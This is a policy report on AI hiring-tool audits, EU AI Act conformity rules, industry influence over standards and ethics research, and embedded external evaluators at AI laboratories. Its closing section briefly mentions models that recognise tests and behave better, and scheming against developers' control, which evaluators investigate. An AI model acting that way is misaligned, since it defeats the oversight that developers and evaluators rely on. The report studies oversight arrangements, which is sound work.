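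The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. But the department doesn't approve auditors, and a vendor may commission the audit of its own product. A firm can therefore qualify as independent even if it hopes the vendor will hire it again next year.

The rules on publication are better. The summary must give the number of applicants in each group and the rate at which the tool selected them, as well as the ratios, so readers can check the arithmetic. The counts reveal an error in the department's own example. One table lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 204, for an impact ratio of 0.97. A second table also divides the same applicants by sex, but its Hispanic men and women add up to 395 applicants and 172 selections, which would make the ratio 0.84.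 The example is invented, but a similar error in a real audit would make the tool look fairer than it was and be much harder to catch from the ratios alone.

Another of the department's examples is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", on which Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could post that result and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, which doesn't require employers to act on an audit's findings. Other laws against discrimination would still apply. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

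### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

About five months after enforcement began, 155 students acting as job seekers searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18 of the employers (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) had posted a notice. Many of the 391 had headquarters or large operations in New York, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), so the percentages may not hold for the city's small firms.

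Surveys suggest that AI hiring tools are widespread, which makes 5% look very low. But Wright and colleagues warn against treating the other 95% as lawbreakers, and list seven possible reasons for a missing document. An employer may have an innocent reason, such as using no such tool, having decided that the law doesn't cover the one it uses, or sending its notices by post or email. It would be in breach if it had never heard of the law, was using the tool while still looking for an auditor, or was withholding an audit to reduce its legal risk. The document may also be online where a job seeker is unlikely to look.

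All seven look the same from outside. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an employer has broken the law because they don't know whether the law applies to it. Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they can't calculate a rate of non-compliance.

Nearly all the posted audits reported impact ratios above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but an employer with a bad result also had good reason not to post it. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence against the employer. An employer could also escape the law by giving the tool less weight in its decisions.

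The law's supporters expected applicants to use the audits to avoid unfair tools, and employers to improve their tools in response. Consumer Reports helped carry out the same study, and its *New Research* concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the documents. Someone who needs a job may apply whatever the audit shows. Applicants also have nothing to compare the tool with, because no law requires employers to publish how biased their human recruiters are.

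### What the auditors ran into

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. They had sent 42 invitations, and some auditors with published audits declined, so the interviewees may not be typical. They conclude that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime.

Getting data was one of the main difficulties. The law places its duties on employers, partly because the city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. But most employers rent their tools, and the vendor keeps the training data and the software's inner workings to itself, so an employer who hires an auditor in good faith may still be unable to supply what the auditor needs.

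The interviewees also disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Groves and colleagues identify four roles, which offer different services. The law requires only a report, so an auditor who wants to help a client repair a biased tool has to offer that as extra work. An auditor who helps redesign the tool may then lose the right to audit it the following year, because the city's rules disqualify anyone who has been involved in developing it.

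Groves and colleagues blame industry lobbying for narrowing the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. Data & Society, a research institute, had objected in its comment on a draft of the rules, *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, that the definition was too narrow. The department described one revision as a way "to ensure greater focus".

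The evidence that lobbying was the cause is suggestive but incomplete. In the last round of consultation, 13 of the 46 comments came from civil society organisations, seven from developers and three from employment platforms, and the department then widened its definition of machine learning. The number of comments is a poor measure of influence, since a single call from a large employer may matter more than a dozen letters. Some of the researchers had also helped to write the civil society comments, so they were not neutral observers.

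The department also had its own reasons to limit the law's scope. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025), who then ran the department, told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the administration which passed the law had given it no new resources. An agency in that position might well choose a narrow definition without any pressure from industry. The result for applicants is the same, but fixing the problem would require money and expertise as much as protection from lobbyists.

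### The state checks the city's work

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of New York City's first two years of enforcing its AI hiring law and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings for the law firm's clients.

The department relied mainly on complaints. The Comptroller's auditors tested this by calling 311, the city's information line, to report problems with hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. They work for a consultancy that sells bias audits, so like DLA Piper they have a commercial reason to tell employers that stricter enforcement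 is coming.

The department received only two complaints about such tools in the two years, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. Mayuga had told the Council in June 2025 that complaints were few and that the department would continue its "education-first approach". But the low number is weak evidence that employers are obeying the law, because most calls are misdirected and rejected applicants rarely know whether software was involved.

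The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results. The department did not use its enforcement workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

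The 32 companies came from lists by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union of employers with published audits. They were therefore the employers that had most visibly tried to comply, and the department's review did not cover the much larger number that had posted nothing. However, the 17 violations are only potential ones, and one company could account for several.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, more help from the technology office, and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a procedure for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations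 the auditors had found.

It isn't clear how far the department could go in enforcing the law on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law does allow proactive enforcement. The text gives some support to both readings, since it does not require the city to wait for a complaint before going to court but also gives the department no right to inspect an employer's hiring process. The department needs no special power to read public web pages, and doing so was enough to find most of what the Comptroller's auditors found.

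### Changes since the Comptroller's report

Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. According to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget and staff, and a new Research and Analytics Division gives it more capacity for data-driven investigations. Algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities, and WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws.

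New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. A separate bill would create an office to take complaints about AI, run public outreach and recommend enforcement.

These steps could fix much of what the Comptroller criticised, but none changes who decides whether a tool is covered. In August 2026 the department's web page on the law still referred readers to the original rule and the 2023 guide.

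### Self-assessment in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main duties on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. This avoids the difficulty in New York, where the duty falls on the employer even though the vendor has the data. The Act also covers far more than bias. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. But for most high-risk systems, nobody outside the company checks any of this before the product goes on sale.

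| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Tools for hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied the official technical standards; otherwise an outside certifying body |
| AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, often an outside body |

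A hiring vendor in Europe will therefore review its own paperwork and sign its own declaration of conformity. National authorities can demand the documents later and fine a company that breaks the rules. New York is stricter in this respect because it requires an outside auditor and published figures.

A provider can also conclude that its system isn't high-risk at all, even if it belongs to a listed category. The Act allows this if the system poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights and does one of four modest jobs:

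- performing a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished
- detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it
- preparing material for an assessment

The provider must write down its reasons and show them to the authorities on request. The 2024 text also requires it to register the system in an EU database, so some record of the decision exists outside the company. New York has no similar requirement for an employer that decides it is exempt.

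Under the Act, unlike New York's rule, a system in one of the listed categories is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work or their behaviour. The second imaginary retailer escaped New York's law by giving the score only a third of the weight. That wouldn't help the vendor in Europe, because a tool that scores applicants almost certainly profiles them, however much weight the employer gives the score.

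How well this works is unknown, because the rules for hiring tools do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that year moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The yearly audits of large platforms

The EU does require outside audits under another law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the law, including the duty to assess the risks its recommendation algorithms create for society.

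The platform chooses the auditor, but the law restricts the relationship more tightly than New York does. The fee can't depend on the result. The firm must not have sold the platform other services related to the audit's subject in the previous year, and it can audit the same platform for at most ten years in a row. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to report how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or explain why it won't. The platform must also publish the audit, though it may first remove confidential information.

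These rules deal with the crudest forms of pressure on an auditor. They do less to counter the ordinary wish to keep business, since a firm in its second year with a client still has eight years of fees to lose.

The first audit reports under the Digital Services Act came out in late 2024, mostly from large accounting and consulting firms. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, which reviews the Act's audit rules, had expected technology corporations and traditional auditors to decide between them what algorithmic auditing would mean in practice. It warned that traditional auditors' habits could weaken the law's intended effect. An accounting firm knows how to check that a company has a risk assessment and follows its own procedure for writing one. It is much harder to judge whether the assessment is right about, say, the effect of a video feed on teenagers, and a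 firm could leave that question aside and still meet its own professional standards.

But the European Commission doesn't have to wait for the auditors. It opened a formal investigation into X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023, before any of these audits had appeared. Two years later it fined the company €120 million over misleading verification badges, a poor public archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. A lenient audit is riskier for everybody involved when the regulator can investigate for itself, because the regulator may later contradict the auditor in public.

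### Vague law or weak enforcement?

Critics of Local Law 144 argue that vague rules let companies decide what compliance means. This is close to what Edelman called legal endogeneity, and much of the evidence from New York fits their argument. Auditors and their clients decided what data to use and what an audit should contain, and the department found almost nothing wrong with the results.

The rule on coverage is a fairly exact three-part test, so "vague" is the wrong word for it. Anyone who knew how an employer weighed its criteria could apply the test in a minute, but only the employer knows, and it can change the weights whenever it likes. Clearer wording wouldn't fix that, but covering every tool that scores applicants would, because an outsider could check whether a tool was covered by looking at the product.

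Defenders of the law can reply that early enforcement is nearly always limited. The department was new to the subject and had no extra money and no earlier law to copy, and its present leadership seems much keener on enforcement. These constraints are a fair excuse for failing to inspect thousands of employers, but a weaker one for finding only one problem in 32 public documents when the department had a workbook for the task.

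A better defence is that compulsory publication gave the critics their evidence. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 44 published reports covering 116 bias audits, all they could find by early November 2024. Before the law, outsiders had to sign an agreement to read HireVue's audit. The Comptroller's auditors could contradict the department only because the documents were public, and the department had found its 32 companies through lists that outsiders had compiled.

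But publication exposes only the employers that publish. An employer that posts a careless audit risks criticism from researchers and the state, while one that quietly declares itself exempt risks almost nothing. More inspectors could make the first employer improve its audit, but might also persuade it to declare itself exempt.

The next few years should help show which explanation is right. If weak enforcement was the main problem, the number of posted audits should rise as the department uses its new staff, even if the rule stays the same. If employers respond by changing their records to give their tools slightly less weight, the definition is at fault.

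## Do companies shape the standards and research by which they are judged?

New York's auditors must use the definitions and ratios in the city's rules. A company that helps write such rules can influence every later evaluation under them without pressuring any evaluator.

Suppose the vendor of the hypothetical hiring tool joins a committee writing a standard for bias audits. The committee needs a scope and a first draft, so the vendor suggests covering the scoring model and offers its internal testing manual. The vendor has three employees on the committee, while a workers' group can afford to send one person to every other meeting. When a member asks whether filters for career gaps matter, the committee finds little research, because the companies that fund the field have mostly paid for work on scoring models. The finished standard requires the impact ratio of the scoring model at its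 default cut-off, so an honest auditor who follows it will report 0.90.

A company can shape a standard without anyone lying, and its draft may be the best one available. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant technology companies, which have the expertise but also an interest in the outcome.

### How the EU's expert group dropped its red lines

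In 2018 the European Commission appointed a group of experts to write the AI ethics guidelines that Floridi proposed as a public standard. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that 26 of the 52 members represented companies or their lobby groups, and only four were experts in ethics. The software company SAP had an employee in the group and belonged to DigitalEurope, a lobby association with its own seat. The group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on SAP's supervisory board.

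The philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of drafting "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by face recognition, and systems that hide that they are AI.

In *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (EUobserver, 2022), Metzinger says that Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, instructed him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. He says industry representatives had threatened to leave the group if the word stayed. The guidelines, published in April 2019, referred to "critical concerns" instead of red lines.

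Others support some of this. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, had made sure that the term "red lines" disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment on that, but EUobserver quotes her describing the group as very diverse, with members from all kinds of backgrounds. Metzinger (2019) had also complained before publication, in slides for a European Parliament event in March, that industry dominated the guidelines. The mathematician Olle Häggström shared Metzinger's disappointment, but also disclosed in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that he had helped Metzinger with text that the group rejected.

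Companies didn't win every argument. When Google's representative proposed copying part of Google's ethics guidelines into the document, other members refused. Companies also weren't the only ones to threaten to leave. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become too intelligent to control. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Floridi, threatened to withdraw unless the section was removed, and the group reduced it to a footnote.

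Floridi's laboratory at Oxford received funding from Google and Microsoft. Another member, Andrea Renda, held a professorship that Google paid for. Both told EUobserver that the money had no influence on their work. Funding isn't needed to explain Floridi's objection, since many members considered the risks unrealistic. The Commission refused to release the members' declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data, so outsiders can't check what anyone disclosed.

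EUobserver also found internal documents in which the Commission had planned for more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones. A spokesperson defended the final choice by pointing to the members' range of expertise and said the group's work hadn't only been about ethics.

In *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, an article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished in part, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he wasn't proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject.

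The AI Act of 2024 partly restored the red lines. It bans social scoring, restricts police use of live face recognition in public places, and requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines, but it doesn't apply to military AI. So the expert group's decision didn't bind the legislators, who took up much of Metzinger's list five years later. Metzinger's complaint about ethics washing was partly about that delay, because he thinks companies prolong ethical debates to postpone laws.

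### Who writes the AI Act's standards?

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce the system's risks to an acceptable level and to use suitable data, but it doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. The Commission has left such details to two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, which write technical standards for Europe. If the Commission approves one of their standards, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. Most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance, so in practice they will check their systems against the standard.

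CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21, and do not publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, tried to reconstruct one in *Bias baked in* (2025), mainly from LinkedIn. It found 143 people who said they were involved. Of these, 55% worked for companies (54 people) or consultancies (24). Another 23 people came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

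This count covers people who advertise their membership, which consultants have more reason to do than civil servants. When the campaigners asked the European Commission, it still acknowledged that industry had the majority. But a year later, in reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The membership may have changed, or the two counts may have classified people differently. An "independent" expert could be a retired engineer or a consultant with corporate clients. The Commission can't easily settle the question, because the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

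The number of seats is also a rough guide to influence. A company with offices in several EU countries can join the national standards body in each of them, and each body sends its own delegation. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it turned out that "they all have the same line manager". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said a draft often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. Companies that already have an internal policy can submit it, and the closer the final standard is to that policy, the less they have to change.

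Shrishak also warned that a standard might prescribe steps for finding and correcting bias. A company could take every step and still sell a biased system, and the law would treat it as compliant. Such a standard wouldn't necessarily be the work of lobbyists. Standards bodies tend to write rules about processes anyway, and philosophers would also struggle to agree on how much bias is too much.

There are several checks on companies' influence over standards. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems, including with how detailed the requirements were. The Commission also rejected an international standard on AI management as a way to meet one of the Act's requirements, because the standard uses a different concept of risk. Trade unions lead the task group on inclusiveness, and an association of small businesses runs the working group drafting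 the risk management standard. The EU gives the consumers' standards organisation about €1.37 million a year for its work on all subjects, including AI.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. Her decision concerns the Commission's supervision, so it doesn't establish whether the finished standards will protect anyone.

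The case for industry's role is that the work needs people who know how the systems are built, and that companies will be the main users of the standards. The legal scholars Yeung and Shaw accept technical standards in general but want an exception for politically contested ones. According to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, they think the Commission should oversee those itself, through "common specifications". In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, but said it would reconsider if the committee's standards proved inadequate.

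### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. Independent experts led the drafting, and about a thousand participants could comment. The companies that build the models also had separate workshops with these experts.

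Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that large technology companies used privileged access to weaken the rules. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, says that the code became weaker at each stage until its protections for human rights were optional.

A change between two drafts doesn't show who caused it. Companies may have asked for it, or the drafters may have decided that the Act didn't support the stricter version. But even without meetings, the companies had an advantage, because the voluntary code achieves little unless they sign it, and everybody involved in the drafting knew that. Meta refused to sign even the final text, which it said went further than the Act, so at least one large company didn't get what it wanted.

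### Who pays for research on AI ethics?

Standards committees rely on research, and so do auditors when they choose a measure of fairness. Times Higher Education reported Metzinger's warning that technology companies fund academic work on AI ethics to create an illusion of action and stall regulation.

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) measured how common corporate funding is among computer science professors. They searched the websites and CVs of 267 professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for funding from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They counted a professor as working on AI ethics if the professor had published at least one paper on the subject between January 2015 and April 2020.

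| | All professors | Professors working on AI | Professors with an AI ethics paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 267 | 135 | 49 |
| Funding sources known | 149 | 83 | 33 |
| Direct funding from the 14 companies, as a share of those known | 77 (52%) | 48 (58%) | 19 (58%) |

They also used a broader measure, which added people who had ever worked for one of the companies, even as an intern or consultant, or had received support from one as a graduate student or postdoc. On that measure, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers for whom there was enough information had a tie, which is where the 97% figure comes from.

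Sixteen of the 49 ethics researchers published too little about their funding to classify, so the true share with direct funding could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. The 58% is probably too high, because a single grant on a web page was enough for a "yes", while a "no" required a reasonably complete CV. The table shows that ethics researchers were no more likely to have company money than other AI researchers. That makes it seem less likely that companies made a special effort to buy ethicists, though ethicists without such ties may still be hard to find. The four universities are also among the richest and best connected, so the figures may not hold elsewhere.

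Abdalla and Abdalla compare large technology companies with the tobacco industry, which funded scientists to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking, but they don't allege the same intent. Lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release their internal documents, and there has been no comparable release from technology companies. Leaked documents show that Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" in some research, but university researchers with Google grants don't take instructions from its public relations staff.

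#### What a funding tie proves

A tie to a company gives a researcher something to gain or lose, but it doesn't show that a particular finding is wrong. Measuring an effect on findings would require comparing the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers who studied the same question. Reviews of drug trials have done this and found that company-funded trials more often favour the company's product, even when their methods are sound, partly because companies publish selectively. Abdalla and Abdalla counted ties but did not compare conclusions, so their study can't establish that AI research has the same problem.

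Funding can distort a field without changing anyone's mind. Abdalla told EUobserver that the main effect is self-selection, since critics of the technology companies are less likely to apply for their money. Suppose 50 researchers think that unfair algorithms mostly need better mathematics, and another 50 think they mostly need stricter laws. Companies fund 30 from the first camp and 5 from the second. If funded researchers publish two papers a year and the others publish one, the first camp will produce 80 papers a year and the second 55. A committee that reads the literature will find that 59% of the papers favour mathematics, even though the researchers are evenly split and all sincere.

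Disclosure doesn't correct this, because each of the 135 papers could carry an accurate funding statement. Disclosure still helps readers judge an individual paper, and companies also point to funding when it suits them. Google once questioned research by a group critical of the company on the grounds that Oracle, a rival, had funded the group.

#### The FAccT conference

FAccT, the leading academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, published the pymetrics audit in 2021. At least six of its 11 sponsors and supporters that year were technology companies, according to *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022). At least nine members of its steering committee worked for technology firms, and the smaller executive committee had nobody from a civil rights or activist organisation.

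Young and colleagues used the pymetrics paper as their main example of conflicted research. Christo Wilson, who led the audit, was on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. The reviewers didn't know who the authors were, which normally protects against favouritism but here probably also hid that four of the eight worked for pymetrics, including its chief executive. FAccT didn't yet require authors to disclose all their funding to reviewers. Pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently audited".

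They also doubt that the authors would have submitted the paper if the audit had gone badly. The contract weakens this objection somewhat, because it gave the Northeastern researchers the right to publish a bad result. But they didn't have to publish, and pymetrics' employees would hardly have put their names to a paper saying that their product had failed, though the researchers might have published it alone.

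Young and colleagues argue more broadly that a conference where companies pay for the receptions and help run the committees will favour technical questions, such as whether a hiring tool satisfies the four-fifths rule, over political ones, such as whether employers should use such tools at all. The evidence for this effect is thinner than the evidence for the ties, since they examined one paper closely and did not compare accepted papers with rejected ones. FAccT also published their criticism and, four years later, Birhane and colleagues' paper on capture. But Young and colleagues argue that critics who publish in the same proceedings as companies lend credibility to the companies' papers. This is hard to test, because both excluding critics and including them would count as evidence of capture.

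In 2022 the conference began publishing more detailed funding disclosures for each paper. Young and colleagues wanted a register of funding for the whole field.

### How companies influence American policy

Companies can influence the rules by means other than research. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked experts in January and February 2024 which methods companies were using in the United States. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each: two with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, and ten with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. They approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible methods and asked which mattered most.

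| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influence which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby in meetings and at social events | 13 |
| Academia | Fund research and promote sympathetic academics | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold unfavourable information and release favourable examples | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
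| Media | Influence news coverage | 7 |

Donations and gifts came up in only four interviews. The ranking shows what these experts noticed, which may differ from what changes laws. A private promise of a future job could be very effective without any outsider noticing it. The sample also left out current employees of the companies, who know the most about the companies' methods but have the strongest reason to play them down.

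Agenda-setting is the most closely connected to evaluations. Some experts worried that voluntary policies, such as Anthropic's 2023 plan for testing models at rising levels of ability, would become the template for regulation. Others described companies choosing how harm is measured. One researcher complained that developers treat the diversity of people in AI-generated images as the main test of ethics, which draws attention away from uses such as surveillance. Even a perfect result on that test would not show how the police use a developer's other products.

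Most of the experts interviewed did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues agree that the accusation would be premature, and they consider some industry participation desirable. They use the word "capture" only when company influence leads to a policy that harms the public. Most interviewees feared weak rules or none at all. Only three raised Stigler's older concern that industries use regulation to keep out competitors. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might like to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them nothing and force their rivals to catch up.

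Birhane and colleagues used news coverage instead of interviews. They classified 249 instances of 27 methods of influence in 100 articles, and found that attempts to influence how people talk and think about AI were among the most common, often with the argument that regulation stifles innovation. This fits the experts' emphasis on agenda-setting, although public argument is also the easiest kind of influence for reporters to see. They say they didn't try to measure how much capture occurs.

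### The White House accord and an industry standards body

In 2026 American policy moved towards letting AI companies write more of their own rules. In late September, President Trump hosted executives at the White House for the signing of a voluntary safety pact, which he described as "almost a constitution". KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) found investors and founders in San Francisco delighted with the government's reluctance to regulate. Because the pact is voluntary, its value depends on whether the signatories keep to it when a rival is about to release a better model.

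*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report from 14 September that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed such a body in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers and is funded by their fees.

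One argument for such a body is expertise. The laboratories know how their models fail, and a government agency would have to hire many of the same people at lower salaries. Another argument is speed. The Commission first asked for standards on AI in May 2023, and by February 2026 it had not approved any for the AI Act. Models change so quickly that a test could be obsolete before a committee like JTC 21 had defined its terms.

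A government regulator might also be captured. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that many groups besides AI companies would try to influence one, including lawyers, teachers and doctors whose work AI threatens. That is a fair warning, but the regulator would at least be a third party that could hear both those groups and the AI companies. The groups might have no say in a body that the companies run.

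The main objection is that the companies would write their own test. Each laboratory knows roughly how its next model will perform, so it can tell which threshold would delay a release. All would benefit from a threshold that every current model passes. Competition could counter this, because a laboratory ahead on safety would gain from a strict test that its rivals fail. Elon Musk's proposal in September that companies test each other's models before release relies on the same rivalry. But rivals that meet regularly and face the same critics may find it easier to agree on a mild test than to fight over a strict one.

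Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find faults but can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. She wants agreed measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and an obligation to fix what the testers find. Without these, she fears, evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise".

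FINRA has such powers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves most of its rules. An AI body could copy the industry funding and expert staff without the compulsory membership or government supervision, but it would then resemble FINRA mainly in its funding. Congress would probably have to require membership and provide for supervision, and the Trump administration has said that it doesn't share the laboratories' view of the risks.

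## How independent are the outside evaluators of the leading AI laboratories?

An industry body that tests AI models would need to know what happens inside the laboratories, and until recently outsiders rarely did. They usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why that is too late. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it. Much of the danger depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover everything the model does. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. The Hugging Face break-in arose during development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

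Embedded evaluators are supposed to close this gap. They belong to an outside organisation but work inside an AI company, with access to its non-public systems and records. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit such evaluators. On 12 September Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes as a response to Anthropic's promise.

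The phrase is vague, since a new recruit in the accounts department and a senior safety researcher are both employees. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published at the end of that month, welcomed the promises but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if the companies gave their findings little weight when making decisions.

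### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to omit certain sensitive findings from what they publish. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) that their access nearly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

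OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and listed four evaluators. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control, a behaviour known as scheming. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation by its models. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, will help monitor and debug training.

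| | METR at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | None for METR's assessment of research speed, but free use of Anthropic's models | None for Transluce; OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace |
| Choice of staff | Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess | OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
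| Access | Internal tools and systems, nearly on a par with Anthropic's own risk team | Apollo: selected models, training data and monitoring records. METR: samples from one training run. Transluce: a handful of models and selected tests. Goodfire: models' inner workings |
| Contact with employees | About 15 interviews for the assessment of research speed | Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
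| Redaction | Anthropic may remove non-public information | OpenAI may ask Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information; Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Right to disclose limits | METR may reveal that Anthropic redacted something, and whether a finding depended on it | Apollo and Transluce may explain how redactions affected their conclusions; Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused |
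| Escalation | METR can publish its risk analysis even if Anthropic objects | Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives, then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said such conversations help evaluators find their blind spots.

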